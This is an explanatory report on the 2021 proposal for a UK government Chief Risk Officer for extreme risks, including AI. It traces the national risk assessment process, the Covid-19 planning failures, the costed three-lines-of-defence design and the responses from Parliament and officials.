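# The proposal for a UK government Chief Risk Officer for extreme risks

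## How the UK managed extreme risks before 2021

A Chief Risk Officer (CRO) is a senior person who oversees how an organisation manages its risks, without managing each risk personally. Many private firms have one. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), published in June 2021 by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, called on the UK government to appoint one. The new official would be accountable for how the whole of government dealt with extreme risks, including those from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The report's lead authors were Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher on threats to humanity's survival, and Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who ran the think tank and had both worked in government. The government has not created the post in that form. The report based its case on what it described as faults in the existing arrangements, which Covid-19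 had just put under severe strain.

### What counts as an extreme risk

Ord and colleagues use "extreme risk" for a high-impact threat with global reach. The term covers global catastrophic risks, which could cause great loss of life or value across the world. As a rough threshold, they cite research papers that use the loss of 10% or more of the human population, or nearly 800 million people in 2021. The term also covers existential risks, which could cause humanity's early extinction or permanently and drastically destroy its potential. The two differ in whether humanity could recover. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to Parliament from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues write that the Black Death would count as a global catastrophe, and humanity recovered from it. Humanity has never experienced an existential catastrophe,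 so there is no record from which to estimate how often they happen.

Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach*, estimates about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The largest risk, at one in ten, is AI whose goals do not match human ones. Engineered pandemics account for one in 30 and natural pandemics for only one in 10,000. These are one researcher's rough estimates, and most of the criticisms of government below do not depend on them.

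The House of Lords' Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning used a wider definition. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), counted any high-impact event, global, national or regional, that would damage many aspects of society and compromise the government's strategic objectives. A long power cut confined to Britain would qualify. It would not meet the global test in *Future Proof*, although *Future Proof* also raises concerns about the electricity grid. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at the Cambridge centre, used an even lower threshold of thousands of deaths. People who called for better management of "extreme risks" in 2021 could therefore have in mind events that differed in size by a factor of a hundred thousand. Covid-19 easily met the Lords' definition but fell far short of the 10% threshold.

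### From department to register

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit in the Cabinet Office, ran the process for assessing national risks. Every two years it compiled the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the UK. The 2019 edition covered about 130 risks.

According to the House of Lords committee, each department began by scanning its own policy area for dangers and writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one. This was a subjective judgement that fell somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one, and officials meant it as a planning tool, not a prediction. The Secretariat then convened groups of independent experts to challenge the scenarios. The departments filled in a template for each risk, and their chief scientific advisers reviewed the results. Finally, the Government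 Chief Scientific Adviser, the deputy national security advisers and committees of officials and ministers signed off the whole assessment.

Each scenario carried a score from one to five for likelihood and another for impact. One extra point of likelihood meant that the event was ten times more probable. The impact score drew on several measures, including human welfare, economic damage, disruption to essential services and harm to security. Hilton set out the bands for two of them:

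| Score | Economic cost | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to £10 million | 1–8 |
| 2 | £10–100 million | 9–40 |
| 3 | £100 million–£1 billion | 41–200 |
| 4 | £1–10 billion | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | over £10 billion | over 1,000 |

The top band has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 1,001 people in the UK and one that killed 6.7 million, a tenth of the population, would both score five for deaths. Hilton calculated that if the scale had continued in the same pattern, Covid-19 would have scored seven or eight and the 2008–09 financial crisis about seven. Two events had therefore exceeded the scale within about twelve years.

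After each National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the Cabinet Office published a public version, the National Risk Register (NRR), with advice for households and businesses. Local partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies received a restricted version of the NSRA and used it to draw up their own plans.

The government also assigned each risk to a lead department, which had to prepare for it with support from the others. That department's Secretary of State was responsible. This arrangement suits a rail accident or a flood, where one department has most of the expertise. It is less suited to a whole-system risk, such as a pandemic or a national power outage, which would affect every part of government and society. The health department could lead on a pandemic, but it did not run the schools, the borders or the public finances.

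### What the assessment left out

To enter the NSRA in 2019, a risk had to have a sufficient chance of occurring within the next two years. The window had once been longer. According to Hilton, officials looked five years ahead until 2019, and the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2017) does cover five years. (The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, from 2024, has other figures: five years for the register and twenty for the classified assessment. The Lords committee, however, had read a version of the assessment itself, and its two years agree with Hilton's.)

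Officials also set a minimum likelihood for inclusion, so they considered scenarios expected less than once in 100,000 years but left them out of the document. Hilton objected that this assumes someone can estimate the likelihood, and that where there is little evidence, officials would be relying on a very speculative guess to decide whether to tell ministers about a risk at all.

In practice, the estimates relied on recent events. Volcanic ash was not added to the assessment until 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although evidence from the 1700s had long suggested that such an event was highly probable. Disinformation first appeared in the 2020 register, after it had led to attacks on 5G infrastructure.

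Advanced AI could hardly have qualified under a process like this, mainly because of the short window and the reliance on precedent. The full list is secret, so outsiders have to infer this from the rules, which are fairly clear. Ord and colleagues cite a survey of hundreds of scientists whose median date for human-level AI was 2040, nearly two decades beyond the window, and there was no past disaster from which to calculate a rate. The floor probably mattered less, because Ord's estimate of one in ten over a century, spread evenly, is about one in a thousand a year, a hundred times the floor.

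In June 2021 the Prime Minister announced an Office for Science and Technology Strategy, with a team to scan for emerging technologies. The House of Lords committee found no plans for that team's work to inform the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA).

### The Covid-19 example

For a decade before Covid-19, the government ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority security risks. It listed pandemic influenza separately from emerging infectious diseases, a category that includes new coronaviruses. In the 2017 register, the Cabinet Office estimated that an emerging infection could cause up to 100 deaths. By February 2021, when Hilton gave his evidence, Covid-19 had killed more than 100,000 people in the UK.

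The low figure seems to follow from an assumption that the disease could be contained. An exhibit published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) sets out an official worst-case scenario for an emerging infection. In it, a cluster of similar illnesses prompts infection control in hospitals and other public health measures, which can control the spread. The officials who wrote it acknowledged that a new airborne disease might pass steadily from person to person, but they did not base the scenario on that possibility.

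Influenza planners had similarly used the Spanish flu of 1918 as their worst case because the NHS could reasonably plan for it. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist, told MPs in 2011 that the true worst case was a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those it infected, but planners thought this almost impossible to prepare for. Hilton saw a serious flaw in this approach, because officials compared risks by their worst-case scenarios as if these were objective measures of danger, when some partly reflected what the government felt able to handle.

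The plans then followed the scenario. In its 2011 pandemic strategy the Department of Health dealt with influenza, and the measures it discussed for slowing the spread went little further than possible school closures and isolating the ill. There was no plan for a lockdown, which became one of the main responses to Covid-19 in developed countries. The department did not revise the strategy after a 2014 review of the evidence on mass gatherings, or after Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for a flu pandemic. (Hilton's complaint does not require lockdowns to have been a good idea. A flexible plan would have weighed them up in advance.)

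Some of this is hindsight. The civil servants Hilton interviewed thought the 2017 estimate was justifiable on the evidence of the time. Hilton disagreed, pointing out that the World Economic Forum had warned in 2016 of a SARS-like disease that could kill tens of millions. The National Audit Office (2021), which audits public spending for Parliament, found the UK underprepared "like many other governments". Ord notes that the countries with better plans tended to be those that had lived through the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s. This is some evidence against blaming the design of Whitehall alone, since recent experience of a similar disease may have mattered more than any system of oversight.

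### Who checked the plans

A better scenario would have helped only if somebody had made sure that the department planned for it. In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Risk management in the UK* (2020), Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon found no set process, body of expertise or oversight mechanism to ensure that departments' plans were adequate. As a result, the quality of planning varied widely. Hilton praised the Thames Estuary plan, which the Environment Agency can adapt to different rates of sea-level rise, and contrasted it with the fixed pandemic strategy.

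Their evidence was fairly thin: about a dozen interviews with current and former civil servants, mostly from before the pandemic, and a close study of one area of planning. Hilton was also an advocate who had worked with Lord Rees to get the Lords committee set up and later contributed the risk-management section of *Future Proof*. But officials have since confirmed the main point. The House of Lords committee reported that the Secretariat had no power to formally audit a department's preparedness or interrogate its plans. Katharine Hammond, who directed the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it was principally a "co-ordinating" body. It was not in charge of how other departments prepared.

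Ministers had once filled part of this gap. Under David Cameron, Prime Minister from 2010 to 2016, a subcommittee of the National Security Council oversaw preparations for threats and hazards, including pandemic influenza. Oliver Letwin, a senior Cabinet minister, ran it. Both men told the inquiry that departments would act on such work only if the Cabinet backed it. The subcommittee last met in February 2017, and the government removed it from the committee structure in July 2019. Hammond said that ministers could have reconvened it, but accepted that it had in effect been abolished. When the pandemic began a few months later, no group of ministers was overseeing preparedness across government.

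### How private firms divide the work

Hilton and Baylon took their suggested remedy, a government CRO, from business. Many firms, including those in finance, follow a model called the "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who run each part of the business. They own the risks that arise there and have to plan for them. In a bank, for example, the lending team answers for its bad loans. The second line oversees the first. It is led by a CRO who sits at board level, sets the firm's risk policies, runs the risk assessment and makes sure that every part of the firm acts on it. The third line is an audit function with some independence from daily operations, which reports to the board on whether risk management is working.

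A CRO often has to tell powerful colleagues things they would prefer not to hear, so it matters whom the CRO reports to. Ord writes that in private firms, much of the CRO's authority comes from reporting both to the chief executive and to the chair of a board-level risk committee, who is usually independent. A chief executive who would like to ignore a warning then knows that the chair has also heard it.

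By this standard, the UK government had a first line in 2021 but little behind it. Departments owned their risks, and the Secretariat did half the job of a second line, since it ran the assessment but could not make anyone act on the results. Risks to the government's own operations had a clearer chain of command. Government actuaries explained in *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) that finance staff generally managed these risks on behalf of each department's accounting officer, the official (usually the permanent secretary) who answers to Parliament for the department's spending and management. But policy officials normally handled risks to the country.

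The comparison with business is imperfect because a chief executive can overrule the head of a division. Secretaries of State answered for their risk plans to the Cabinet Office and, according to the House of Lords committee, "arguably, the Prime Minister".

### The Integrated Review

In March 2021 the government published its Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy, which made resilience at home and overseas one of four overarching objectives. Ministers promised a comprehensive national resilience strategy by the end of the year, covering prevention and recovery as well as response. They said it would address "low-probability, catastrophic-impact" threats, which the NSRA tended to leave out, and promised to review the NSRA's methodology.

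Ord and colleagues welcomed all this, with reservations. They were surprised by how little the review covered AI, and disappointed that it barely mentioned laboratory accidents and biological weapons. They also thought the government would have to move quickly, because they expected public willingness to prepare for the next disaster to fade, and because new posts and units would need money in the approaching Comprehensive Spending Review. Ord and Dannreuther wrote on the think tank's website that the government's "new-found attention to extreme risks provides grounds for optimism", but that it now needed a concrete plan. The resilience strategy had not yet been written, so they had a chance to supply that plan.

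## What the 2021 proposal asked for

Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon suggested a government Chief Risk Officer in 2020, and Toby Ord developed the idea into a costed design. In *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to the House of Lords committee in January 2021, Ord asked for a "Deputy National Security Adviser - Extreme Risks", a new post at an existing Whitehall rank. Later that year, in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk Management*, a working paper for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Ord (2021) kept the structure, staffing and budget but called the official a Chief Risk Officer. Ord and colleagues then published a shorter version in *Future Proof* on 2 June.

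The January evidence included an offer of outside help. Ord had identified three possible philanthropic sources, worth around £5 million, and about 20 people were interested in leading or working in the new bodies. He left the offer out of the working paper, perhaps wisely, since critics could easily have attacked a donor-funded office that supervised ministers.

By June the post was part of one of 19 recommendations. The recommendations ranged from screening DNA orders for dangerous pathogens to changing how the Treasury weighs future costs and benefits. Ord and colleagues presented the structure as their ideal but accepted that the government might prefer something smaller.

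### Eight units inside departments

The design follows the three lines of defence that many firms use. Closest to each risk would be a Risk Ownership Unit, a team of two to six civil servants inside a department or public body. Ord proposed eight of them, with 24 staff between them:

| Unit | Where it would sit | Staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Business department | 3 | £260,000 |
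| Biological security | Health department or the new National Institute for Health Protection | 6 | £514,000 |
| Extreme climate change | Business or environment department | 3 | £259,000 |
| Defence and cybersecurity | Ministry of Defence | 3 | £272,000 |
| Electrical grid | Business department or Civil Contingencies Secretariat | 2 | £182,000 |
| Extreme risks research | UK Research and Innovation, a public research funder | 3 | £248,000 |
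| Extreme risk management | Civil Contingencies Secretariat or Treasury | 2 | £182,000 |
| International extreme risks | Foreign Office | 2 | £172,000 |

Their remits were narrow. The climate unit, for example, would concentrate on the roughly 5% chance that temperatures rise by more than six degrees, rather than on general climate policy. The grid unit would look at solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and cyber attacks. The risk management unit, which had no particular danger to cover, would work on reforming the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and getting the Treasury to give more weight to the long term.

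Ord and colleagues thought departments already managed ordinary risks quite effectively, but extreme risks much less so. They wanted each unit to belong fully to its department, with the minister's support, rather than act as an outpost of the CRO. This looks optimistic given the staffing, because the grid, risk management and international units would each have a single official to coordinate with both the CRO's office and the whole host department.

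### The Chief Risk Officer's powers

The CRO would lead an Office for Risk Management with ten other staff and have overall responsibility for risk management across government. Ord and colleagues wanted the CRO to be able to assign a risk to a particular minister and hold that minister to account for the response. The office would also check that departments' plans were fit for purpose and lend them experts. Hilton and Baylon had found that nobody was doing this work.

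The CRO's staff would also carry out regular vulnerability assessments. In addition to the NSRA's scores for likelihood and impact, they would rate how exposed the country was, based on the strength of existing precautions, the government's ability to manage a crisis, and how fast the threat would arrive. A fairly likely event with good plans in place might then matter less than an unlikely one with none. This would suit AI and other new dangers particularly well, because officials can check whether a plan exists even when there are no past disasters from which to calculate a probability.

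Ord and colleagues hoped that other countries would also appoint CROs, and that all the CROs would meet every year to compare risk assessments, much as central banks cooperate through the Bank for International Settlements.

Ord thought the CRO would need "substantial clout and independence to succeed". The clout would come from being a very senior official with vocal support from politicians and from the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service. The right person would care more about extreme risks than about short-term emergencies or promotion. To be independent, the CRO would report to both the Cabinet Secretary and the chair of a new Oversight Committee, a double reporting line modelled on the one in private firms.

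The budget suggests a lower rank than this language does. Ord budgeted £120,000 for the CRO's salary, or about £193,000 with pension, national insurance and office costs. He budgeted the same total for a biosecurity liaison officer at Grade 3, two ranks below a permanent secretary. An official at that level would have found it hard to tell Cabinet ministers that their plans were inadequate. *Future Proof* also weakened the reporting line by having the CRO report to the committee's chair and to "the appropriate departmental head", such as a permanent secretary. A permanent secretary runs one department, whereas the Cabinet Secretary has authority across all of them.

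### An institute outside government

A National Extreme Risks Institute would provide independent checks. Its 13 staff would be a mix of technical experts, former civil servants and support staff. The experts would make their own assessments of extreme risks and "red-team" departments by looking for weaknesses in their plans as an opponent would. They would also point out dangers that no particular Secretary of State was responsible for. Ord and colleagues cited Switzerland, where an independent institute provides a separate view of national risks, which reduces the chance of groupthink.

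The Institute would answer to Parliament and publish a major report alongside each NSRA and each Spending Review, when the Treasury sets departments' budgets. Its experts would have security clearances to read confidential material. Ord and colleagues wanted an endowment to fund it, because a body that depended on annual grants would be easy to cut in a decade without a major crisis.

The Oversight Committee would bring together the units, the CRO and the Institute. In the working paper, Ord gave the chair to the head of the Institute. This conflicts with the Institute's role as independent auditor of the system, because its head would also be one of the CRO's two bosses and so share responsibility for the work under audit. Ord and colleagues added the option of a parliamentarian as chair, which avoids this conflict.

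The documents are also unclear about how much the Institute's advice would bind the CRO. Both the working paper and *Future Proof* list "implementing" the Institute's recommendations among the duties of the CRO's office, but Ord also wrote that the CRO would ultimately decide which ones to adopt.

### How the system would handle an AI risk

Ord and colleagues divided the risks from AI into misuse, accidents and slower structural changes, such as a concentration of power in a few companies. They thought accidents would matter more as AI became part of safety-critical systems, including those for energy. They also warned about a future human-level system whose goals did not match human ones.

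Suppose researchers found that an AI system used to run part of the energy network could fail dangerously in conditions its developers had never tested. The AI Risk Unit in the business department would be responsible for dealing with it. The unit would consist of a head at Grade 6 and two officials at Grade 7, the ranks just below the senior civil service. They would draw up a plan, and the Business Secretary would be accountable for it. One of the Grade 7s would take the plan to the AI policy official in the CRO's office, who would check it and could ask for improvements. If the armed forces used similar software, the CRO could make the Defence Secretary responsible for that part of the risk. The Institute's AI expert would examine the danger separately, look for flaws in the plan and send recommendations to the CRO.

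That makes five people working mainly on AI, at a cost of about £418,000 a year. Ord's first projects included six experts to support them by tracking AI progress and its effects, for £570,000 a year. Another £1.62 million would pay for 16 new AI posts across government and a scheme modelled on TechCongress, a US programme that places technologists in Congress.

At least three of the eight units would work on AI, which is another reason someone might want an official at the centre. Besides the AI unit, the Ministry of Defence's unit would work on keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, and the research unit would commission work on AI safety. Ord thought unaligned AI was three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe, but he gave the AI unit half as many people as the biological one.

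A more serious limit is that most leading AI companies are American. In a podcast interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said it was unclear whether regulation in a country such as the UK would do much to prevent a risk from systems that private companies were developing elsewhere. A British CRO could make sure the country was prepared for an AI disaster and press for international agreements, but would have little direct control over whether a disaster happened.

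### What it would cost

Ord put the total at £8.26 million a year. Half of that, £4.12 million, would run the new structure: £2.08 million for the eight units, £999,000 for the CRO's office of 11 posts and £1.02 million for the Institute. The other £4.14 million would pay for first projects, of which AI took £2.19 million, defence and cybersecurity £1.63 million, and biosecurity £318,000. (There are small slips in the arithmetic. The three parts of the structure add up to about £4.10 million, and the salary rates for the 16 AI posts seem to have changed places.)

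Nearly all of this money would go on staff, and none on vaccines, stockpiles or hardware. Ord also wanted a pool of computing power for AI safety research and other socially beneficial work, but left it out of the total because nobody had costed it. In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues estimated that the pool would cost £35 million a year, four times as much as the whole CRO scheme.

*Future Proof* gives a figure of £8.3 million for the CRO and the rest of the structure. This appears to include several projects that Ord and colleagues also price separately, such as tracking AI progress and a red team for cyber attacks, so adding up all the recommendations would probably count these twice. The figure for a proposed safety authority for defence software also rose from £538,000 in the working paper to £5 million in June.

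None of this much weakens the claim that the scheme was cheap. For comparison, Ord and colleagues used the forecast government deficit for 2020/21, which rose from £55 billion in March 2020 to £394 billion that November. The £339 billion increase is about 41,000 times the scheme's annual cost. If a disaster on that scale came once a century, the scheme would pay for itself by reducing the average loss by about a quarter of one per cent. Baroness Neville-Jones, a member of Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, wrote in support that the cost of many of the changes would be "a rounding error in any Spending Review".

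The £339 billion is extra borrowing, only some of which better planning would have avoided. The £8.26 million excludes what departments would have to spend once the CRO had persuaded them to prepare properly, which could be far more than the salaries. Even at ten times the price, the scheme would need to prevent only about 2.4% of the loss to cover its cost. The case is weaker on whether it would prevent any. Ord and colleagues describe the three lines as standard practice in industry, but they give no evidence of how many disasters the model has prevented there, or of how well it works when the heads of the divisions are elected politicians.

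### Why the authors wanted one person in charge

The main argument is that governments will keep neglecting rare dangers unless someone is responsible for them. A minister may hold office for a year or two, and a severe pandemic may be decades away, so there is always something more pressing to do. Ord and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the urgent". The ministerial subcommittee on threats and hazards stopped meeting in 2017, which supports their argument.

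A CRO might not escape the same pressure. Ord wanted the post to cover "the full breadth of the risk portfolio", which includes floods and cyber attacks as well as events that might end civilisation. A CRO who spent each winter on floods could neglect AI as easily as a minister could. The dedicated units and the Institute would give some protection, because their staff would not have to deal with floods.

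The authors expected public interest to fade, which was another reason to set up permanent institutions quickly. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord concluded that there had been less interest to begin with than people in biosecurity had expected. They had predicted panic followed by neglect, but he thought the panic never came. In his view, the UK spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and the US did even worse.

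Ord and colleagues also argued that when many departments share a risk, no one has to answer for it. They described the problem they were trying to solve as "less one of coordination, and more one of establishing clear accountability". Another committee would therefore not have satisfied them, because departments could meet regularly and exchange information and might still have nobody whose career would suffer if the plan was bad.

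### How likely the authors thought disaster was

The proposal rested on a belief that extreme risks are not especially improbable. In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's future, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by unaligned AI at 1 in 10. By his estimates, AI accounts for more than half of the total risk.

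Ord told the House of Lords committee that these figures were "rough personal estimates" and that other experts would differ. He was a little less careful in the working paper. He kept the word "rough" in the table's caption, but left out the note about other experts and changed "I estimate", which he had written in January, to "I calculate".

Ord has not published new numbers since. In 2024 he explained that he had usually rounded the originals to the nearest factor of ten and that none had "moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He saw mixed developments in AI risk, as language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text and governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, from November 2025, he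 said the case for existential risk from AI was "certainly less speculative" than when he wrote the book. He still thought it plausible that no catastrophe would come, and said that people who found the worry overblown deserved respect.

The case for the proposal does not depend on Ord's exact estimates. Someone who thought they were a hundred times too high could still support an £8 million scheme because of pandemics like Covid-19. The estimates matter more for deciding what a CRO should work on first. Someone who accepted them would start with AI, while a sceptic would probably start with pandemics or the electricity grid.

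### Silos and the lighter option

Ord and colleagues anticipated the objection that the new structure might become a silo that dealt with extreme risks while everyone else ignored them. They replied largely that the alternative was worse, because without a CRO no single person would be responsible and risk owners would face no real check. They relied on the Oversight Committee for coordination and on the units to spread good habits through their departments.

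This partial answer explains why a silo might be worth accepting, but the rest of a department may well leave extreme risks to its small unit. Much would still depend on whether the minister took an interest, which was the original problem.

The proposal also included a cheaper version, in which the government would extend the National Audit Office's remit and do without the Institute. This would save up to £1.02 million a year and use auditors who already report to Parliament. Ord and colleagues thought it would keep the audit function but lose the specialist knowledge. That knowledge matters for AI, because an auditor without it could confirm that a department has a plan but not whether the plan makes technical sense.

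### What the proposal left unsettled

Ord and colleagues describe the CRO as "a single point of accountability" for the proper management of risks across government, but they also want ministers to remain accountable for the risks assigned to their departments. These roles are compatible if a minister answers for a particular plan and the CRO answers for whether every risk has an owner and a plan that somebody has checked. This is probably what they meant, although they do not say so explicitly.

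The proposal leaves open what would happen if the CRO found a plan inadequate and the minister refused to pay for a better one. Ord and colleagues suggest no penalty, and no law that would give the CRO's judgement force. British officials normally answer to ministers, so the CRO would need the backing of the Prime Minister and the Cabinet Secretary to hold a minister to account. Without that backing, the CRO and the minister could each blame the other after a disaster. Ord and colleagues also ask for a designated minister to oversee the government's long-term strategy, including its work on extreme risks, but they do not say how that minister and the CRO would divide the work.

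The papers also did not settle where the office would sit. In the working paper, Ord wrote that it would "ideally" be an extension of the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, but in the same list of proposals he wrote that the CRO's team would "ideally" be a non-departmental public body, which works at arm's length from ministers. Extending the Secretariat would put the CRO close to the Prime Minister and to the NSRA, which Ord had explicitly placed under the new official in January, but the CRO would be criticising the government from within one of its central departments. An arm's-length body could speak more freely, though it seems unlikely that it could assign responsibilities to the Cabinet. *Future Proof* repeated the preference for extending the Secretariat, said that other arrangements would also work, and did not mention an arm's-length body for the CRO.

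## How Parliament and officials responded, 2021 to 2022

In the first week after *Future Proof* was published, the American news site Axios ran *The world needs a chief risk officer*, which told leaders around the world to read the report and picked out the CRO as its most important idea. The article described CROs only as officials who would look through government policy for possible disasters, and left out the reporting lines and auditors that made up much of the design.

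The following month Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, opened the government's call for evidence on its resilience strategy. She said that ministers needed to understand the work on AI, hostile acts and natural disasters by organisations such as Ord's institute in Oxford, but she did not commit the government to a new post. Ord, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Angus Mercer later quoted her in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a briefing from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. By the time she spoke, a House of Lords committee had finished hearing witnesses and was deciding what to recommend.

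### The House of Lords recommendation

The House of Lords committee heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions between November 2020 and June 2021, and received 99 written submissions. The witnesses included former chief scientific advisers, insurers, military commanders and three novelists. In December 2021 the committee recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, a public body outside any department, with a Government Chief Risk Officer at its head.

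The Office would set standards for how well departments should prepare and audit departments against them. It could commission research and bring together subject experts, and a permanent council of experts would challenge its work. It would also keep a digital library of lessons from past emergencies and exercises. Ministers would sign off annual reports on the audits and put them before Parliament for debate. The committee also wanted the government to set a target for spending on resilience, based on the Office's assessment of what the country needed.

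The committee had heard that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat could not do this work. Its director, Roger Hargreaves, described his approach to departments as "carrot rather than stick". Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, a think tank, doubted that the Secretariat had the authority to make departments consider risk in their decisions.

### How much the Lords owed to "Future Proof"

The committee credits four witnesses in the paragraphs before the recommendation, but not Ord. Tim Stone, chairman of the Nuclear Industry Association, wanted an accountable group that did not depend on the electoral cycle. The statistician David Spiegelhalter asked for a high-profile body or person to scrutinise preparations. Oliver Letwin, the former Cabinet minister, wanted an independent body with legal powers. Brian Collins, vice-chair of the National Preparedness Commission, wanted an arm's-length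 body that could press regulators and Parliament to coordinate their work.

None of them uses the title "Chief Risk Officer" in the remarks the committee quotes. Ord did not appear in person, and in his written evidence he had called the post a Deputy National Security Adviser. *Future Proof* came out only three weeks before the last hearing.

The title may have reached the committee through Cambridge, where CSER had published Hilton and Baylon's suggestion of a government CRO in 2020. Three of the committee's twelve members declared links to CSER and probably knew of the idea. Lord Browne and Lord Triesman were visiting researchers there, and Lord Rees was involved in its research. But the Office would be an outside auditor that put public pressure on ministers. That looks more like what Letwin and Spiegelhalter described than like the CRO in *Future Proof*, who would work within government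 and leave the auditing to others. Several people therefore seem to have reached similar answers after Covid-19, and the think tank was one influence on the report among others.

### Why the Lords did not want a minister

Some witnesses suggested a minister for resilience instead. The committee agreed with Letwin that this would fail for the same reason that departments neglect rare dangers. They thought the new minister would also be short of money, and would never have the rank to tell the Chancellor and the Prime Minister to spend more on something that was not happening.

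The difficulty is that a CRO would have even less rank than a minister. Letwin's answer was to rely on publicity. He wanted a body that would keep attention on the subject, brief the media aggressively, stir up politicians and report every year on whether the government had followed its advice. (The committee's text attributes this passage to Spiegelhalter, but its footnote gives Letwin, and the speaker's reference to "all three of us" fits the panel on which Letwin appeared.)

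This answer is reasonable, since a public warning that the government had ignored an audit would embarrass it even if the auditor had no power over budgets. But the answer depends on the auditor being hard to remove. Letwin asked for a body set up by law, whereas the committee's recommendation does not mention legislation. Without it, a future Prime Minister could close the Office almost as easily as the government dropped the subcommittee that Letwin once ran.

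### Would a CRO let departments off the hook?

The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, took up the idea next while following up the National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). The committee's *Oral evidence* (2022) records a hearing on 12 January 2022 at which Geoffrey Clifton-Brown MP asked Alex Chisholm whether the government had appointed a CRO. Chisholm was permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office and chief operating officer of the civil service.

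Chisholm did not back the proposal for a Chief Risk Officer (CRO). The government had not settled its view, but Chisholm was personally "a little bit sceptical", arguing that officials in departments and public bodies needed to feel responsible for their own risks and might stop worrying about a risk if they thought it was the CRO's problem. Chisholm did support a head of the risk management profession, who would oversee skills, methods and guidance across the civil service without being responsible for the risks themselves.

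Clifton-Brown replied that this was a misunderstanding of the job. A CRO would advise across government on how to plan for a risk and divide the work between departments, while permanent secretaries would stay responsible for their own parts. Meg Hillier, the Labour MP who chaired the committee, compared the arrangement to cybersecurity, where everyone has a password to protect but somebody still has overall responsibility.

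The MPs had the stronger argument, because neither the Lords nor Ord and colleagues had proposed taking risks away from departments. In their briefing, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer compared the CRO to a conductor, who isn't expected to play the solos. Chisholm's worry still has some basis, because the think tank's phrase "a single point of accountability" could suggest that others would be less accountable.

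Chris Wormald, permanent secretary at the health department, made a related argument from how Whitehall handles money. The Treasury advises departments on spending and keeps the rules consistent, but each accounting officer makes the final decision. Wormald found it "genuinely extraordinary" to be defending personal responsibility to the Public Accounts Committee, whose work depends on it. The example arguably supports the MPs' case more than Wormald's, because if accounting officers can remain responsible for money while the Treasury oversees them, they could presumably remain responsible for risks under a CRO.

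### Could one person do the job?

Wormald objected mainly on practical grounds, doubting that anyone could do for government what a CRO does for a bank. Public spending covers about 40% of the economy, while even the biggest bank is a tiny fraction of that. Chisholm added that the national risk assessment covered 130 kinds of risk, and that nobody could be an expert on nuclear safety, floods and terrorism at once.

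Hillier pointed out that the chief scientific adviser also covers a very wide range of subjects, and that people may have thought the job impossible before it was created. A CRO would draw on the chief medical officer, the Environment Agency and other specialists. When Wormald agreed that finding a suitable person was a real concern, Hillier asked, "How do you know until you try?"

Much of this objection disappears if the CRO's job is to check plans. Someone who isn't an epidemiologist can ask whether the education department has a plan for closing schools in a pandemic. Judging whether the plan is any good is harder, and a CRO would need expert staff to do it. Ord had budgeted for ten, which seems few for 130 risks.

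Shaun Bailey, another member, cited the vaccine taskforce as evidence that the government could manage a risk well from one place. Wormald accepted the point but said the example supported both sides, because the taskforce had succeeded by giving specialists a lot of freedom and was outside the Cabinet Office.

By the end the two sides were closer than they had first appeared. Wormald called central challenge to departments "absolutely essential" and accepted that some other countries had a stronger version of the post. They still disagreed about authority. Hillier had suggested that Hargreaves would find it hard to tell a permanent secretary what to do. Wormald objected that nobody without the right expertise should be telling the chief medical officer what to do, and Hillier explained that she had meant only within a planning exercise. Neither said what would happen if a department did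 not act on the CRO's challenge, a question Ord and colleagues had also left open.

### What officials offered instead

Hargreaves told the MPs that the Secretariat already challenged departments and gave them common methods, which he described as the second line of defence. In 2022 he hoped to test something closer to the third line, which would assess departments' emergency plans much as the government checks its major building and technology projects. He thought this would achieve much of what the MPs wanted without putting one person in charge.

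It would have been a real improvement, but the Secretariat would have been assessing plans it had helped departments write. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer wanted a separate body to run each line of defence.

Chisholm also said that the three lines of defence were already well established in the Cabinet Office. This may be true for risks to a department's own budgets and projects, which the government mainly used its risk guidance, the Orange Book, to manage. But Hargreaves's plan for a pilot suggests that the three lines were not yet well established for national emergencies.

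Clifton-Brown separately asked about Ord's estimates of existential risk, and whether officials looked at dangers such as uncontrolled AI. Hargreaves had read Ord's *The Precipice* and had met Ord's team two or three times. He thought that such risks needed a global response over decades, and that the government could not plan for them as precisely as for those in the National Risk Register. Officials were considering publishing commentary alongside the next register to start a public debate.

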